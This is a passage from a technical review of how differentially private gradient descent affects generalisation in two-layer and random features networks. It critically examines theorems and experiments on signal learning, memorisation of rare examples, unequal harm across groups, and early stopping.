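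Stopping there keeps the accumulated privacy noise below the signal. The random walk adds a random term of size ησ_bσ_p√(dt) to a filter's response to the data noise of a new example. With the prescribed noise, this term is a small multiple of 1/m at the stopping time, just below the guaranteed signal. In a run four times as long, the term would be twice as large, while the proof's lower bound on the signal would still be 1/m, so the guarantee on test error would eventually fail. Accuracy might not fall, though, because the signal may well keep growing, which the proof doesn't account for.

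Early stopping also limits the privacy cost R, which plays the same role as ρ in the accounting rule for Gaussian noise. Leaving out a constant, its value at the stopping time is

R = m³ / (n² · SNR⁴),

and Theorem 3 gives ε as a constant times R·log(2/δ).

This bound is too optimistic when R is small, because the last step of the proof drops a constant. The preceding step supports ε = R + 2√(R·log(2/δ)), which falls more slowly as R shrinks. With δ = 10⁻⁵, R = 1 gives an ε of about 8, and an ε of 1 requires an R of about 0.02.

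Privacy therefore depends heavily on the number of filters and the SNR. At the lower end of the SNR range with q = 3, R is about m³/n^(2/3). Leaving out constants, an ε of about 8 requires about 32,000 examples with 10 filters per group, and a billion with 100. At the upper end, R doesn't depend on the number of examples, so more data doesn't improve privacy. The guarantee is also narrower than a standard one, which has to hold for any dataset, including one with an extreme outlier. Because there is no clipping, the proof has to assume that no data-noise vector is unusually long, which is very likely for data from this distribution.

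Theorems 2 and 3 also describe different runs. DP-GD needs many more steps to reach a low training loss, and Condition 2, the paper's list of assumptions for DP-GD, requires less noise in longer runs. Under the paper's privacy formula, these two requirements make the privacy loss at least about m³ divided by the square of the target training loss, where m is the number of filters, regardless of the number of examples. For 100 filters and a target of 0.1, the privacy loss is at least about 100 million, which offers no meaningful protection. These theorems therefore don't show that a network can fit its training data closely and have a useful privacy guarantee in the same run.

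The theorems also compare a private network after a short run with a non-private one after a much longer run. Measured by step size times number of steps, DP-GD stops at about m/‖μ‖², while the lower bound of 0.11 on the test error of ordinary gradient descent applies only from a point more than m times later. At the earlier point, Theorem 1 shows only that the test loss of ordinary gradient descent is at least 0.1, and Theorem 3 gives no bound on the test loss of DP-GD to compare with this. Ordinary gradient descent very probably does badly at the earlier point too, since its signal stays near its starting size throughout.

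### The simulation

Shi and colleagues also trained the network with both methods on data that they generated from the same model. They used 1,000 training examples, patches of 2,000 numbers, 100 filters per group, a signal of length 1, a step size of 0.1 and privacy noise with σ_b = 0.01. They varied only the level of the data noise. The training loss fell quickly in every case, but the results on new examples differed:

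| Data noise σ_p | 1/SNR | Accuracy of ordinary GD | Accuracy of DP-GD | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5 | almost 100% | almost 100% | near zero for both |
| 0.3 | 13.4 | 95% | 100% | lower by about 0.2 with DP-GD |
| 0.5 | 22.4 | 75% | 95% | below 0.2 with DP-GD |

At the highest level of data noise, adding privacy noise reduced the error rate from 25% to 5%. The pattern also fits the theory if q was 3. The predicted range for 1/SNR is then about 10 to 32, so the methods should tie at 4.5 and differ at 13.4 and 22.4. But the paper's description of the runs gives neither q nor κ, and the predicted range leaves out constants, so the match could be partly luck.

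The simulation is far from the conditions of the theorems. With this many examples and filters, the proof for DP-GD requires patches with at least 10¹⁴ entries, but the runs used 2,000. At σ_p = 0.5, the privacy noise was about 70 times the value given by the formula in Theorem 3, if its constant is 1. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their settings are milder than the theory requires and take the results as a sign that the theory holds more generally. That is reasonable for accuracy, because a benefit that appears at d = 2,000 can't depend on the extreme dimensions the proof needs.

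The runs are weaker evidence for the mechanism. The paper plots losses and accuracies but not the filters' responses, so we can't tell whether the noise helped by carrying filters past κ. Ordinary gradient descent also reached 75% at the highest noise level, well above the 50% expected from guessing, so it must have learned some of the signal, whereas in the theory the signal would have stayed near its starting size. The paper also gives no ε for these runs, so they compare noiseless training with noisy training at an unstated level of privacy.

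### What Shi and colleagues claim

Shi and colleagues present their work as an existence result. They chose the task, the network, the conditions and the experiments to show that privacy can increase accuracy in at least one case, and they conclude that there isn't always a trade-off between privacy and accuracy. One valid example is enough for that conclusion. They say their simplifications were needed to make the analysis tractable, and that the limits on the SNR are "not intended to guide practice".

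In their introduction, they more ambitiously describe the result as "offering valuable guidance for model design and hyperparameter selection". The disclaimer is easier to defend, because a practitioner applying the theorems would need to know the SNR of a real dataset and then choose κ, the step size and the noise to match it. In practice, the noise also has to be chosen to meet the privacy budget, rather than to best help the signal.

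The paper also discusses two studies that reached less favourable conclusions. It contrasts its result with that of the first, by Ding and colleagues. The second, *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), reports that the test error of DP-SGD on rare or atypical examples is significantly higher than its error overall. The paper describes this study as showing the opposite, that DP-SGD can improve generalisation on data with many such examples. In Zhang and colleagues' model, the patch without the main signal still contains patterns specific to each class, and a network has to memorise some of them to recognise rare examples. Clipping and privacy noise both interfere with this memorisation. In the task that Shi and colleagues constructed, that patch contains nothing about the label, so a network does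 not need to memorise it.

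## The view that privacy noise harms what the network learns

Shi and colleagues showed that privacy noise can help one kind of network find a weak signal. In three other analyses of similar two-layer networks, on data with the same split between a signal patch and a data-noise patch, private training makes the network worse. The three analyses differ on whether the network loses the signal itself, the features of small groups, or the odd details that identify rare examples.

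### Weak signals under privacy noise

Ding and colleagues analysed DP-GD without clipping. Their activation function is max(0, z)^q with q above 2, so a filter's slope keeps rising with its response and never levels off. They proved that the network learns the signal if two quantities are both larger than about 1:

SNR^q · n and SNR · nε.

Ordinary gradient descent needs only SNR^q · n to be large. With q = 3 and 1,000 training examples, this requires an SNR of at least 0.1. Privacy adds the condition on SNR · nε. Privacy noise must mask each example's whole contribution to the gradient, and when the SNR is low, most of that contribution is data noise. The algorithm therefore scales the privacy noise to the data noise, which is larger than the signal, and some of the privacy noise falls along the signal direction. At a fixed privacy budget, the accumulated noise in that direction and the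 growth of the signal can both increase in proportion to the number of steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the ratio of noise to signal is (1 + 1/SNR)/(nε), or about 1% for 1,000 examples, ε = 1 and an SNR of 0.1.

Ding and colleagues conclude from this that private training needs a stronger signal than ordinary training. The reasoning is plausible, but the theorem gives it little support. At ε = 1, the extra condition requires an SNR of only 0.001, far below the 0.1 that ordinary training already needs. It is the stricter condition only when ε is below 0.01, but the theorem assumes that ε is larger than 1/√n, which is about 0.03. Apart from constants and logarithms, the extra condition is never the stricter one in the range the theorem covers, for any n and any q above 2. The theorem also proves only that the network succeeds under certain conditions, not that it fails when SNR · nε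 is small.

The assumptions about the starting weights are also a problem. They require the size of the weights to lie between a lower and an upper limit, but the lower limit exceeds the upper one unless the SNR is at least about nε. With 1,000 examples and ε = 1, the signal would have to be at least about 1,000 times as long as the data noise, and any method should be able to learn a signal that strong.

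The proof also covers only runs short enough for the accumulated privacy noise to stay small. With everything else fixed, the maximum number of steps is proportional to nε.

### When private training still memorises

Ordinary training memorises data noise instead of learning the signal when SNR^q · n is below about 1. In their other main theorem, Ding and colleagues proved that private training does the same if ε is also larger than the SNR. In the example with q = 3 and 1,000 examples, ordinary training memorises when the SNR is below 0.1, so any ε above 0.1 is large enough. The paper says the exception is when ε ≤ n^(−q), which would be one billionth here, but its own inequality gives n^(−1/q), which is 0.1. The difference hardly matters in practice because the assumptions about the starting weights already require ε to be at least 1.

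A network in this situation can reach a small training loss while its test loss stays above 0.1. Ding and colleagues say this holds regardless of sample size and privacy budget. But a larger sample can take the network out of this situation by raising SNR^q · n, which passes 1 at 8,000 examples when the SNR is 0.05.

The privacy budget also matters, because differential privacy limits memorisation. Suppose a network has learned no signal, so it correctly labels half of the examples it hasn't trained on. If δ is negligible, training on an example can raise the chance of labelling it correctly to at most 1 − e^(−ε)/2, which is 82% at ε = 1 and 99.7% at ε = 5. At ε = 1, such a network therefore can't fit nearly all of its training examples. The result on training loss also assumes that a suitable step size exists, and at such a small ε there evidently isn't one. The claim that private networks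 can still memorise is much more believable at ε = 5 or more.

Ding and colleagues also trained the network, with 10 filters and q = 3, for 500 passes over generated data with patches of 1,000 numbers each. They tracked the largest response of any filter to the signal, and the largest response of any filter to the data noise in any training example.

| SNR | ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2 | Signal learning leads, as without privacy |
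| 0.6 | 5 or 1 | Close to training without privacy |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Memorisation is no longer below signal learning, though it is without privacy |
| 0.2 | 5, 1 or 0.2 | Memorisation leads, with or without privacy |

The runs at an SNR of 0.6 are the best evidence in the paper that strong privacy can interfere with learning a signal that ordinary training would pick up. The theorem doesn't explain these runs well. Even with 100 training examples, SNR · nε would be 12 at ε = 0.2, which is well above 1, so the constants that the theorem leaves out would have to be large.

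At an SNR of 0.2 and ε = 0.2, the responses to data noise also rose in the filters for the wrong label. Ding and colleagues take this as a sign that privacy amplifies memorisation. But a filter's response to data noise also includes the random walk from the privacy noise, which is larger along longer vectors. Some of the rise may therefore come from privacy noise rather than from anything the filter learned from the example.

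They recommend strengthening the signal before private training starts, for instance by using features from a network already trained on public data. This fits earlier experiments in which handcrafted or pretrained features improved DP-SGD, and it doesn't depend on the details of the theorem.

### What privacy noise adds to the test loss

Xu and Chen (2026), in *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks*, studied a setting closer to practice, with clipping, random batches and ordinary ReLU activations. Each of their two classes has a common feature and a rare one, which play the same role as the signal. For example, most photographs of cars might show a wheel, while a few show only a door handle.

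Their main theorem bounds the test loss separately for each group of examples that share a class and a feature. After T steps it is at most

e^(−aT) · (loss at the start) + O(1/(√n · γΛ)) + O(m/(γΛF)).

Here γ is the group's share of the training data and m is the number of filters per class. The feature-to-noise ratio F is the length of the feature divided by the standard deviation of the privacy noise in the averaged gradient. The clipping factor Λ is the clipping length C divided by the combined length of the feature and the data noise, so it is small when clipping shrinks the group's gradients a lot. The rate a is proportional to γΛ times the squared length of the feature.

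The term with e^(−aT) is the error from what the network has not yet learned, and it approaches zero as T grows. The middle term comes from having a finite sample and doesn't depend on T. The last term comes from the privacy noise, whose standard deviation grows as √T at a fixed privacy budget, so this term grows as √T too. The bound therefore has the same U-shape as in the earlier example with a single weight, but here the network has a nonlinear activation function.

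The privacy term becomes easier to interpret when we substitute the definitions of Λ and F. With batch size B and noise multiplier σ, it is

(mσ/(Bγ)) · (1 + 1/SNR).

The clipping length C cancels because a smaller C shrinks the gradients and the noise equally. This leaves the factor 1 + 1/SNR from the analysis by Ding and colleagues, so in both theories privacy does more harm when the signal is short compared with the data noise.

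An upper bound alone doesn't prove harm, so Xu and Chen also proved a lower bound. It concerns the average over many runs, because a lucky draw of the noise can improve a single one. Once the run is long enough, the expected loss is at least

(the part not yet learned) + Ω(dσ_p²/(γF²)) − O(1/(γ√n)),

where σ_p is again the standard deviation of the data noise in each coordinate and d is the length of a patch. Doubling the privacy noise quadruples the middle term. The bound demonstrates harm only when this term exceeds the subtracted one, so for a small amount of noise and a small sample it rules out nothing. Both theorems also assume that the privacy noise is well below the feature in size, and that the loss on every test example stays above some positive constant. Xu and Chen regard this as mild because the noise makes a perfect fit unlikely, but it means that the theorems can't describe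 a private network that drives its loss to zero.

Privacy noise can raise the loss without lowering accuracy. If the output for the right class leads by 3, the loss is 0.05. If noise cuts the lead to 1, the loss rises to 0.31, but the prediction stays correct until the lead disappears. Xu and Chen simulated two equally common classes, varying the feature length from 0 to 21 and the standard deviation of the privacy noise from 0 to 4. Accuracy changed abruptly between a region where the noise was harmless and one where it was harmful. Extrapolating from a mild privacy setting is therefore risky, because a network that loses no accuracy at one noise level may lose a lot at a slightly higher one.

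### Why some groups lose more than others

Reports of unequal harm go back to 2019, when Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for poorly represented classes. Under the bound by Xu and Chen, a group may be harmed more because it has short features, a small share of the data, or large gradients that clipping shrinks heavily. They tested this on generated data with 450 training examples, patches of 100 numbers and data noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 per coordinate. The last column below shows the privacy term for their settings, calculated with the rewritten formula.

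| Group | Feature length | Share of data | SNR | Privacy term, relative to the top row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1, common feature | 4 | 44% | 2 | 1 |
| Class 1, rare feature | 2 | 22% | 1 | 2.7 |
| Class 2, common feature | 1.5 | 22% | 0.75 | 3.1 |
| Class 2, rare feature | 0.5 | 11% | 0.25 | 13 |

In the experiment, test loss generally rose and the gaps between groups widened as privacy noise increased. Groups with longer features had lower losses. The experiment can't separate the effect of feature length from that of group size, because the group with the longest feature also had the most examples.

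Unequal groups also complicate early stopping. Suppose, with invented constants, that the bound for a common group is e^(−0.05T) + 0.01√T, leaving out the sampling term. This bound is lowest after 91 steps, at 0.11. For a group with the same features but a quarter of the share, the bound is e^(−0.0125T) + 0.04√T, which is lowest after 167 steps, at 0.64. Stopping at 91 steps leaves the smaller group at 0.70. The general pattern follows from the theorem, because a small group learns more slowly and privacy noise adds more to its bound at every run length. A stopping time that suits the average example can therefore be too early for a small group, and no stopping time removes the gap between the groups.

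Xu and Chen also ran experiments on real images at ε = 3 and δ = 10⁻⁵. To shorten the features, they added a border of background around each picture and then shrank the result to the picture's original size.

| Share of padding | 0% | 26% | 50% | 62% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 58% | 54% | 51% | 48% | 46% |

A separate test on MNIST varied the number of examples of the digit 5 and kept 3,000 of every other digit. Accuracy on the digit 5 was 97% with 3,000 examples of it, 96% with 1,000, 93% with 500 and 71% with 100.

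Both results are in the direction the theory predicts, but neither isolates the effect of privacy. Smaller objects and rarer digits are harder for non-private networks too, and the paper reports no non-private accuracies for the same images. An experiment on freezing provides stronger evidence. The least important weights stop changing early in training and so stop accumulating noise, which raised accuracy on MNIST from 95.1% to 96.7% at ε = 1.

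Pretraining on public data can reduce the damage. A pretrained network starts with a lower loss and needs fewer private steps, so each step needs less noise. Xu and Chen cite Berrada and colleagues (2023), who found that private networks with pretraining and large batches had only marginal differences in accuracy between groups. But the benefit depends on how well the public data match the private data. When Xu and Chen rotated the private images by 67.5 degrees after pretraining on upright ones, the accuracy of a large pretrained network on CIFAR-10 fell from 91% to 37%. In their theory, pretraining can do worse than starting from scratch if the pretrained features are misleading enough to make the starting loss higher than with random weights.

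### Why memorising rare examples can be useful

Shi and colleagues and Ding and colleagues both used data whose noise never recurs, so memorisation never helps on new examples. But in real data, an oddity in one training picture may turn up again in a test picture.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built a theory around this point. The theory treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, seen from different angles and against different backgrounds. A few subpopulations are common, and a long tail of others are rare. A training set will therefore contain many singletons, which are the only examples of their subpopulations.

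Suppose a training set of n photographs has only one of an unusual bird, and nothing else in the data reveals its label. If pictures like it make up about 1/n of all photographs, memorising the label will improve accuracy on the whole subpopulation. If they are far rarer, the memorised label will probably never be useful. A single photograph isn't enough to tell which is the case, so an algorithm has to memorise the useless one-off examples as well to benefit from the useful ones.

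Failing to memorise a singleton, the only training example from its subpopulation, raises test error by an amount that depends on the average frequency of subpopulations that appear exactly once. Feldman calculated this average for n = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, with the frequency of the i-th most common proportional to 1/i. It is about 0.47/n, so every singleton that the algorithm fails to fit adds at least that much to the expected test error. About 17% of the examples are singletons. With ten equally likely labels, an algorithm that only guesses on singletons gets a tenth of them right, and its test error is about 7 percentage points above the best possible error of about 15%.

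Feldman also defined an algorithm's memorisation of an example as the probability that the trained model labels it correctly, minus the same probability when that example is left out of the training set. Differential privacy limits this difference directly, because the two training sets are neighbours. The limit can be calculated from the curves that Gomez and colleagues computed for attackers. If the model would guess a singleton's label correctly 10% of the time without training on it, training on it can raise this to at most 61% for their classifier at ε = 8, and to about 16% for Gaussian noise at ε = 1. In Feldman's example, privacy would add at least 3 percentage points to the test error at ε = 8 and nearly 7 at ε = 1.

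This loss of accuracy doesn't depend on how the algorithm achieves privacy. If the singletons' labels can't be predicted from the other data, better clipping, a better stopping time or a cleverer way of adding noise can't avoid it. But a network with good pretrained features may be able to classify an unusual bird using what it learned from more ordinary ones, without memorising its label.

Feldman's theory also explains the unequal harm, but differently from Xu and Chen's bound. A group whose members belong mostly to rare subpopulations has more singletons, so it loses more when the algorithm can't memorise.

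The evidence for the theory is fairly good. In a follow-up study, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang estimated which training images standard networks had memorised. Removing those images from the training set reduced test accuracy significantly. They also found many pairs of unusual images, one in the training set and one in the test set, where the network tended to get the test image wrong unless it had trained on the other one. *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP* (2022) extended the tests to language tasks, and describes itself as the first study to do so. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) counts the language results as support for the theory, but cautions that it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

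### How DP-SGD affects rare examples

Zhang and colleagues brought this idea into the two-patch model, with data noise that varies along different directions in each class. An oddly written 3, for example, may lack the usual shape of a 3 but resemble another odd 3 in the training set, so a network can recognise it from memorised patterns rather than from the signal.

They proved that the memorised patterns build up during training, while clipping scales down each contribution and privacy noise disturbs what has built up. They then bounded the test error for all examples and, separately, for rare ones.

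Privacy noise damages memorised patterns more than it damages the signal. The signal is a single fixed direction, so only the noise along that direction matters. A memorised pattern spreads over many directions, and the noise in all of them adds up. In the bound for rare examples, the noise is multiplied by about √d, which is 32 for patches of 1,000 numbers. In the bound for all examples, the factor is about 2.7 at 95% confidence. If the signal and the patterns are equally strong, the noise term is therefore about 12 times as large for the rare examples. Without privacy, the more unusual examples can be easier to classify because their patterns are more distinctive, but enough privacy noise removes this advantage.

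The theorems don't fully establish the headline claim that error is significantly higher on rare examples than overall. They give only upper bounds on the two errors, and the error with the higher bound may not be the higher error. Zhang and colleagues also define rare examples by how strongly they match the filters of a non-private network. This selects the examples on which the non-private network has the greatest advantage, so one would expect private training to do somewhat worse on them.

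In their experiments on generated data with five classes and 500 training examples, ordinary networks learned the signal and memorised patterns to a similar degree when the signal was weak. With DP-SGD at ε = 8, the responses to data noise were much lower, and sometimes negative. With almost no signal, ordinary networks could still classify well if the patterns of the classes differed enough, but private networks could not. When the signal was strong, private networks came close to the best possible accuracy.

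In experiments on real images, Zhang and colleagues trained one network on MNIST and another on CIFAR-10, both for 20 passes over the data with batches of 256, a clipping length of 1, ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. They scored each test image by how much it adds to the variation within its class, which avoids choosing rare images by how well a non-private network does on them. Accuracy without privacy was nearly the same for the highest- and lowest-scoring images, but with DP-SGD it was clearly lower for the highest-scoring, more unusual images on both datasets.

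This is the most direct evidence here that private training harms rare examples in particular, because it includes the non-private comparison that the padding experiments lack. But it doesn't separate the effect of privacy noise from that of clipping. Measuring how much of the harm the noise causes would require a run with clipping but no noise.

Shi and colleagues cite this study as showing a benefit, although its abstract, theorems and experiments all indicate harm. The reason may be a remark after the theorem on memorisation, where Zhang and colleagues call memorisation an "undesirable process" that DP-SGD "mitigates". This sounds like a benefit when read alone, but in the rest of the paper they attribute the higher error to the lost memorisation.

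### When less memorisation is better

Zhang and colleagues found that private training suppresses memorisation, while Ding and colleagues found that memorisation persists and may even increase. Neither finding shows whether the network gets better or worse, because that depends on whether the details it would have memorised appear again.

Wrong labels complicate this further. If a photograph of a common bird has the wrong label, other photographs of that species show what the label should be, and a network that ignores the mistake will do better. Privacy noise could help the network ignore it. A singleton has no similar examples to check its label against, and Feldman shows that memorising the label is still the best policy as long as it is more likely to be right than any other. During training, mislabelled examples look statistically the same as useful examples of rare subpopulations, as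 the survey *SoK* (2023) points out, so DP-SGD suppresses both.

Private training should therefore lose the least accuracy when the labels are unreliable and every important kind of example appears many times. It should lose the most when the labels are good and many test examples each resemble only one or two training examples. Medical datasets can easily meet the second description, because they may include only a few scans of each rare disease, and patients with those diseases may also have the strongest reasons to want privacy.

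## The view that privacy costs almost nothing if training stops in time

In the two-layer networks described so far, privacy noise affected which features the network learned. Bombari and Mondelli studied a network whose features never change, because training adjusts only its last layer. They proved that with enough data and a wide enough network, DP-GD reaches nearly the same test loss as ordinary gradient descent, even when ε is small. The result depends on stopping DP-GD after a training time they give explicitly.

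### The random features model

The network takes an input x of d numbers and passes it through p hidden units. Each unit computes a random weighted sum of the inputs and applies an activation function φ, such as tanh. The output is

f(x) = θ₁·φ(v₁·x) + … + θ_p·φ(v_p·x).

The vectors v₁ to v_p are random and stay fixed, so training changes only the p weights θ, which start at zero. The values φ(v·x) are the random features of x. The output is nonlinear in x but linear in θ, so training amounts to linear regression on these p features with squared-error loss.

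Bombari and Mondelli measure the effect of privacy by the excess risk, defined as the test loss of DP-GD minus the test loss of ordinary gradient descent run to convergence. (Other papers often compare with the best possible model instead.) The non-private run has no ridge penalty or early stopping, and it fits every training label exactly when p is well above n, the number of training examples.

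### The theorem

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the excess risk is, with high probability, no larger in absolute value than

d/(nε) + √(d/n) + √(n/d^(3/2)).

The theorem requires n to be well above d and well below d^(3/2), and p to be at least of order n². The inputs must all have length √d and vary substantially in every direction. These assumptions about the data matter only for accuracy. Because the algorithm clips, its privacy guarantee holds for every dataset, unlike the one Shi and colleagues proved for their task.

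The number of weights doesn't appear in the bound. Earlier bounds on the excess risk from privacy aren't useful for such wide networks. Bombari and Mondelli calculate that the best earlier bound would allow an excess risk of order 1/ε here, which at ε = 1 is about what a network that always outputs zero would have. In the new bound, ε can even shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, provided it stays well above d/n.

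Privacy can add this little test error because the network has more data than it can use. The test error of ordinary gradient descent stops improving once n is well above d, and improves again only as n approaches d². Between these points, the model can learn the linear part of the relationship between inputs and labels, but very little of the rest. About d examples are enough to learn the linear part, and the remaining examples offset the effect of the privacy noise.

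So the finding that privacy does almost no harm to generalisation rests on a comparison with a method that also gains nothing from the extra data. Near the end of the plateau, the test loss of ordinary gradient descent drops sharply, and Bombari and Mondelli say it is unclear whether DP-GD improves as fast. They expect DP-GD to catch up again on the next plateau, between d² and d³, but their proof covers only the lower part of the first plateau.

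### What the bound gives for CIFAR-10

Bombari and Mondelli name CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as standard datasets whose size lies between d and d^(3/2). With every constant set to 1 and the logarithms left out, the terms at ε = 1 are:

| Term | Where it comes from | CIFAR-10 (n = 50,000, d ≈ 3,000) | ImageNet (n ≈ 1.3 million, d ≈ 90,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| d/(nε) | Privacy noise | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| √(d/n) | Stopping early | 0.24 | 0.26 |
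| √(n/d^(3/2)) | Stopping early | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Total | | 0.86 | 0.55 |

If the labels are +1 and −1, a network that always outputs zero has a loss of 1, so an excess risk of 0.86 would be large. Privacy noise contributes the smallest term, and raising ε to 8 would lower the CIFAR-10 total only to about 0.80.

The logarithmic factors in the full theorem rule out a numerical reading. The first term is also multiplied by log⁵n · √log(1/δ), which is about 490,000 for CIFAR-10 with δ = 1/n, so the term becomes 29,000 instead of 0.06. The conditions on n contain logarithms too. With constants of 1, n would have to be above d·log²d and below d^(3/2)/log³d, which is possible only when d is at least about 3 × 10¹⁵.

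Factors like these often come from the method of proof and have little to do with how a network behaves. The theorem describes what happens as n and d grow together and gives no guarantee for a dataset of a particular size. Even without logarithms, the guarantee improves slowly. The sum of the two early-stopping terms is smallest when n = d^(5/4), where it equals 2/d^(1/8). This is 0.74 for d = 3,000, and it falls to 0.1 only when d is about 26 billion.

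The theorem also assumes a very wide network. For CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion weights, all in the last layer. Bombari and Mondelli expect that p well above n would be enough, and they attribute the stricter n² condition to the difficulty of analysing clipping.

### Why clipping almost never happens

Clipping is hard to analyse because it changes the gradient in a way that depends on the current weights. The first part of the proof shows that, with a suitable threshold, clipping almost never takes effect.

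The gradient for a single training example is twice the prediction error times the feature vector. The feature vector has p entries of ordinary size, so its length is of order √p. Bombari and Mondelli set the clipping length C to √p · log²n, so clipping would require a prediction error of order log²n, which is 117 for n = 50,000. Errors that large would be very unusual because the labels are bounded.

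They prove that the error on every training example stays of order log n throughout the run. Without noise, removing any one example barely changes the solution, which rules out a very large error on that example. With noise, they bound the most that the noise is likely to change a prediction at any time before training stops. Clipping probably never occurs, so they can analyse the same run without it.

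But a larger clipping length means proportionally more privacy noise. At n = 50,000, the factor log²n makes the noise 117 times as large as it would be with C = √p.

### Why a wider network doesn't suffer more

Without clipping, and in the limit of very small steps, the weights at any time are those that ordinary gradient descent would have reached plus a Gaussian deviation with mean zero. The loss pulls the weights back towards the least-squares solution, which also limits the deviation. Brown and colleagues found a similar split for linear regression, and here the random features replace the inputs.

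The next step is to work out how much the deviation changes the prediction for a new input. Let τ be the training time, meaning step size times number of steps. The deviation's variance along any one direction is at most of order C²τ²/(nε)². One factor of τ is there because noise accumulates over the run, and the other because a longer run needs more noise to stay within the same budget. The variance of the prediction is this amount times the squared length of the feature vector. Since C² and the squared length are both of order p, the result is about

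p · p · τ²/(nε)² = (pτ)²/(nε)².

At the prescribed stopping time of about d/p, this equals (d/(nε))². A wider network has larger gradients and needs more noise, but it also learns faster, so training can stop sooner and the width cancels out.

Noise added to every weight need not overwhelm a large network, even when the resulting deviation is much longer than the learned weights. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the deviation has a length of about d/(nε), while the weights that ordinary gradient descent learns have a length of about √(n/p). With the CIFAR-10 numbers, ε = 1 and p = n², the deviation is about 13 times as long as the learned weights. It does little harm because it points in a random direction in p dimensions, and a new input picks up only the small part that lies along its own feature vector.

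### Why training can stop at about d/p

The proof also has to show that little is lost by stopping before convergence. As in linear regression, ordinary gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the features vary most. Bombari and Mondelli show that the fastest d directions converge much faster than all the others, at a rate of order p/d compared with p/n. The fast directions therefore need a training time of about d/p, and the slow ones about n/p.

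Suppose there are 20 times as many examples as input dimensions. Ignoring constants in the rates, the run covers the following share of the distance to convergence:

| Training time, in units of d/p | Fast directions | Slow directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 5% |
| 3 | 95% | 14% |
| 5 | 99% | 22% |
| 20 | almost 100% | 63% |
| 60 | almost 100% | 95% |

A network that stops training after about three to five units has learned nearly everything it can in the fast directions. In the slow directions, ordinary gradient descent then mostly fits individual training labels. The proof shows that this later fitting hardly changes the predictions for new inputs. A longer private run would therefore gain little and would need more noise at every step.

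The stopping time gets shorter as the network gets wider because every hidden unit contributes to the change in the output. If the number of weights, p, doubles, the same step size changes the output about twice as much, so the best number of steps halves. For d = 100, d/p falls from 0.01 with 10,000 weights to 0.0025 with 40,000.

The theorem's exact stopping time is d·log²n/p. For n = 2,000, log²n is 58, so the slow directions in the example above would go 94% of the way, and most of the effect of stopping early would be lost. The extra time matters less for very large datasets, because the theorem assumes that n/d grows faster than log²d.

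The last step converts differences in predictions into a difference in loss. If the private network's predictions typically differ from the ordinary network's by a, the squared error can change by a² plus a cross term of up to 2a times the ordinary network's typical error, which is larger than a² when a is small. The squared deviation from privacy noise, (d/(nε))², therefore appears in the theorem as d/(nε). For the same reason, the squared difference caused by stopping early, which is of order d/n + n/d^(3/2), appears with each part under a square root.

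The cross term from privacy noise averages to zero over many draws, so on average the noise adds about (d/(nε))² to the test loss. With the CIFAR-10 numbers at ε = 1, this is 0.004, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The main difficulty in proving the bound is therefore showing that a short training run is enough.

### What the simulations show

Bombari and Mondelli trained random features networks with tanh activations on 2,000 generated examples with d = 100. The label was the sign of the input's component along one fixed direction. The privacy budget was ε = 4 with δ = 1/n. The sample size exceeds d^(3/2) = 1,000, which puts these runs outside the theorem's range, but it is well below d² = 10,000, where the first plateau should end. The runs therefore test whether the theory holds beyond the range covered by the proof.

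In one experiment, Bombari and Mondelli varied the number of training steps and set the noise each time to match the privacy budget. The test loss was U-shaped in the number of steps, and wider networks reached their lowest loss after fewer steps. When the loss was plotted against ηTp/d, which is the training time in units of d/p, the curves for different widths overlapped. This strongly supports the predicted stopping time, because the curves would not have overlapped if the stopping time depended on width in a different way.

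The agreement is more impressive because clipping was probably active. These runs used C = 0.5√p, and the paper's formulas give an initial gradient length of about 1.3√p, so clipping would shorten all the gradients at the start. The scaling with width evidently holds without the large clipping threshold used in the proof.

Another experiment used 40,000 weights and tried many combinations of clipping length and number of steps:

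| Clipping length | Number of steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Very high test loss, because of the noise |
| Large | Small | Poor, because C exceeds typical gradients and adds unnecessary noise |
| Small | Small | Test loss near 1, its starting value, because the network has too little time to learn |
| Small | Large | Low test loss |
| About √p | About d/(ηp) | Low test loss |

A small clipping length C does no harm if the run has enough steps, because it shrinks the gradients and the noise together, much like a smaller step size. Someone tuning a private run could therefore set C low and search for the number of steps, which is safer than setting C high.

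Bombari and Mondelli also trained both layers of a ReLU network on MNIST. With 50,000 images, accuracy under private training rose with width and then levelled off. At a fixed width of 1,000, the gap between DP-GD and ordinary gradient descent tended to vanish as the number of images grew. At ε = 1, results across a grid of clipping lengths and step counts followed a similar pattern to those for random features. These runs show that width need not harm a network when its hidden layer is also trained, though MNIST is easy enough that even a linear classifier does well on it.

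ImageNet's n and d also fall in the range that Bombari and Mondelli describe, but Ponomareva and colleagues report much lower accuracy on it with private training than without. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the network there learned its own features. But it does mean that, in practice, having n between d and d^(3/2) is not enough to prevent privacy from reducing accuracy.

### The missing peak

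Ordinary gradient descent and DP-GD differed most clearly when Bombari and Mondelli varied the network's width in their simulations. With ordinary gradient descent, the test loss peaked sharply at p = n, where the network has just enough weights to fit every training label, and fell again in wider networks, a pattern known as double descent. With DP-GD, the test loss fell steadily with width, without a peak, and levelled off close to the loss of ordinary gradient descent.

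The peak arises because the features hardly vary along some directions when p is close to n. Fitting the labels exactly then requires very large weights along those directions, which make predictions for new inputs very inaccurate. In a much wider network, many sets of weights fit the labels, and gradient descent started from zero finds the one with the smallest norm. Early stopping prevents the peak because training is slowest along the directions where the features hardly vary, so the weights there stay small.

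Bombari and Mondelli take the missing peak as a sign that DP-GD regularises, and compare its effect to that of a ridge penalty. The comparison is apt, but the benefit comes from stopping early and perhaps from clipping. Without clipping, the privacy noise can't produce this benefit on average, because the model is linear in its trained weights and the earlier argument about linear regression applies.

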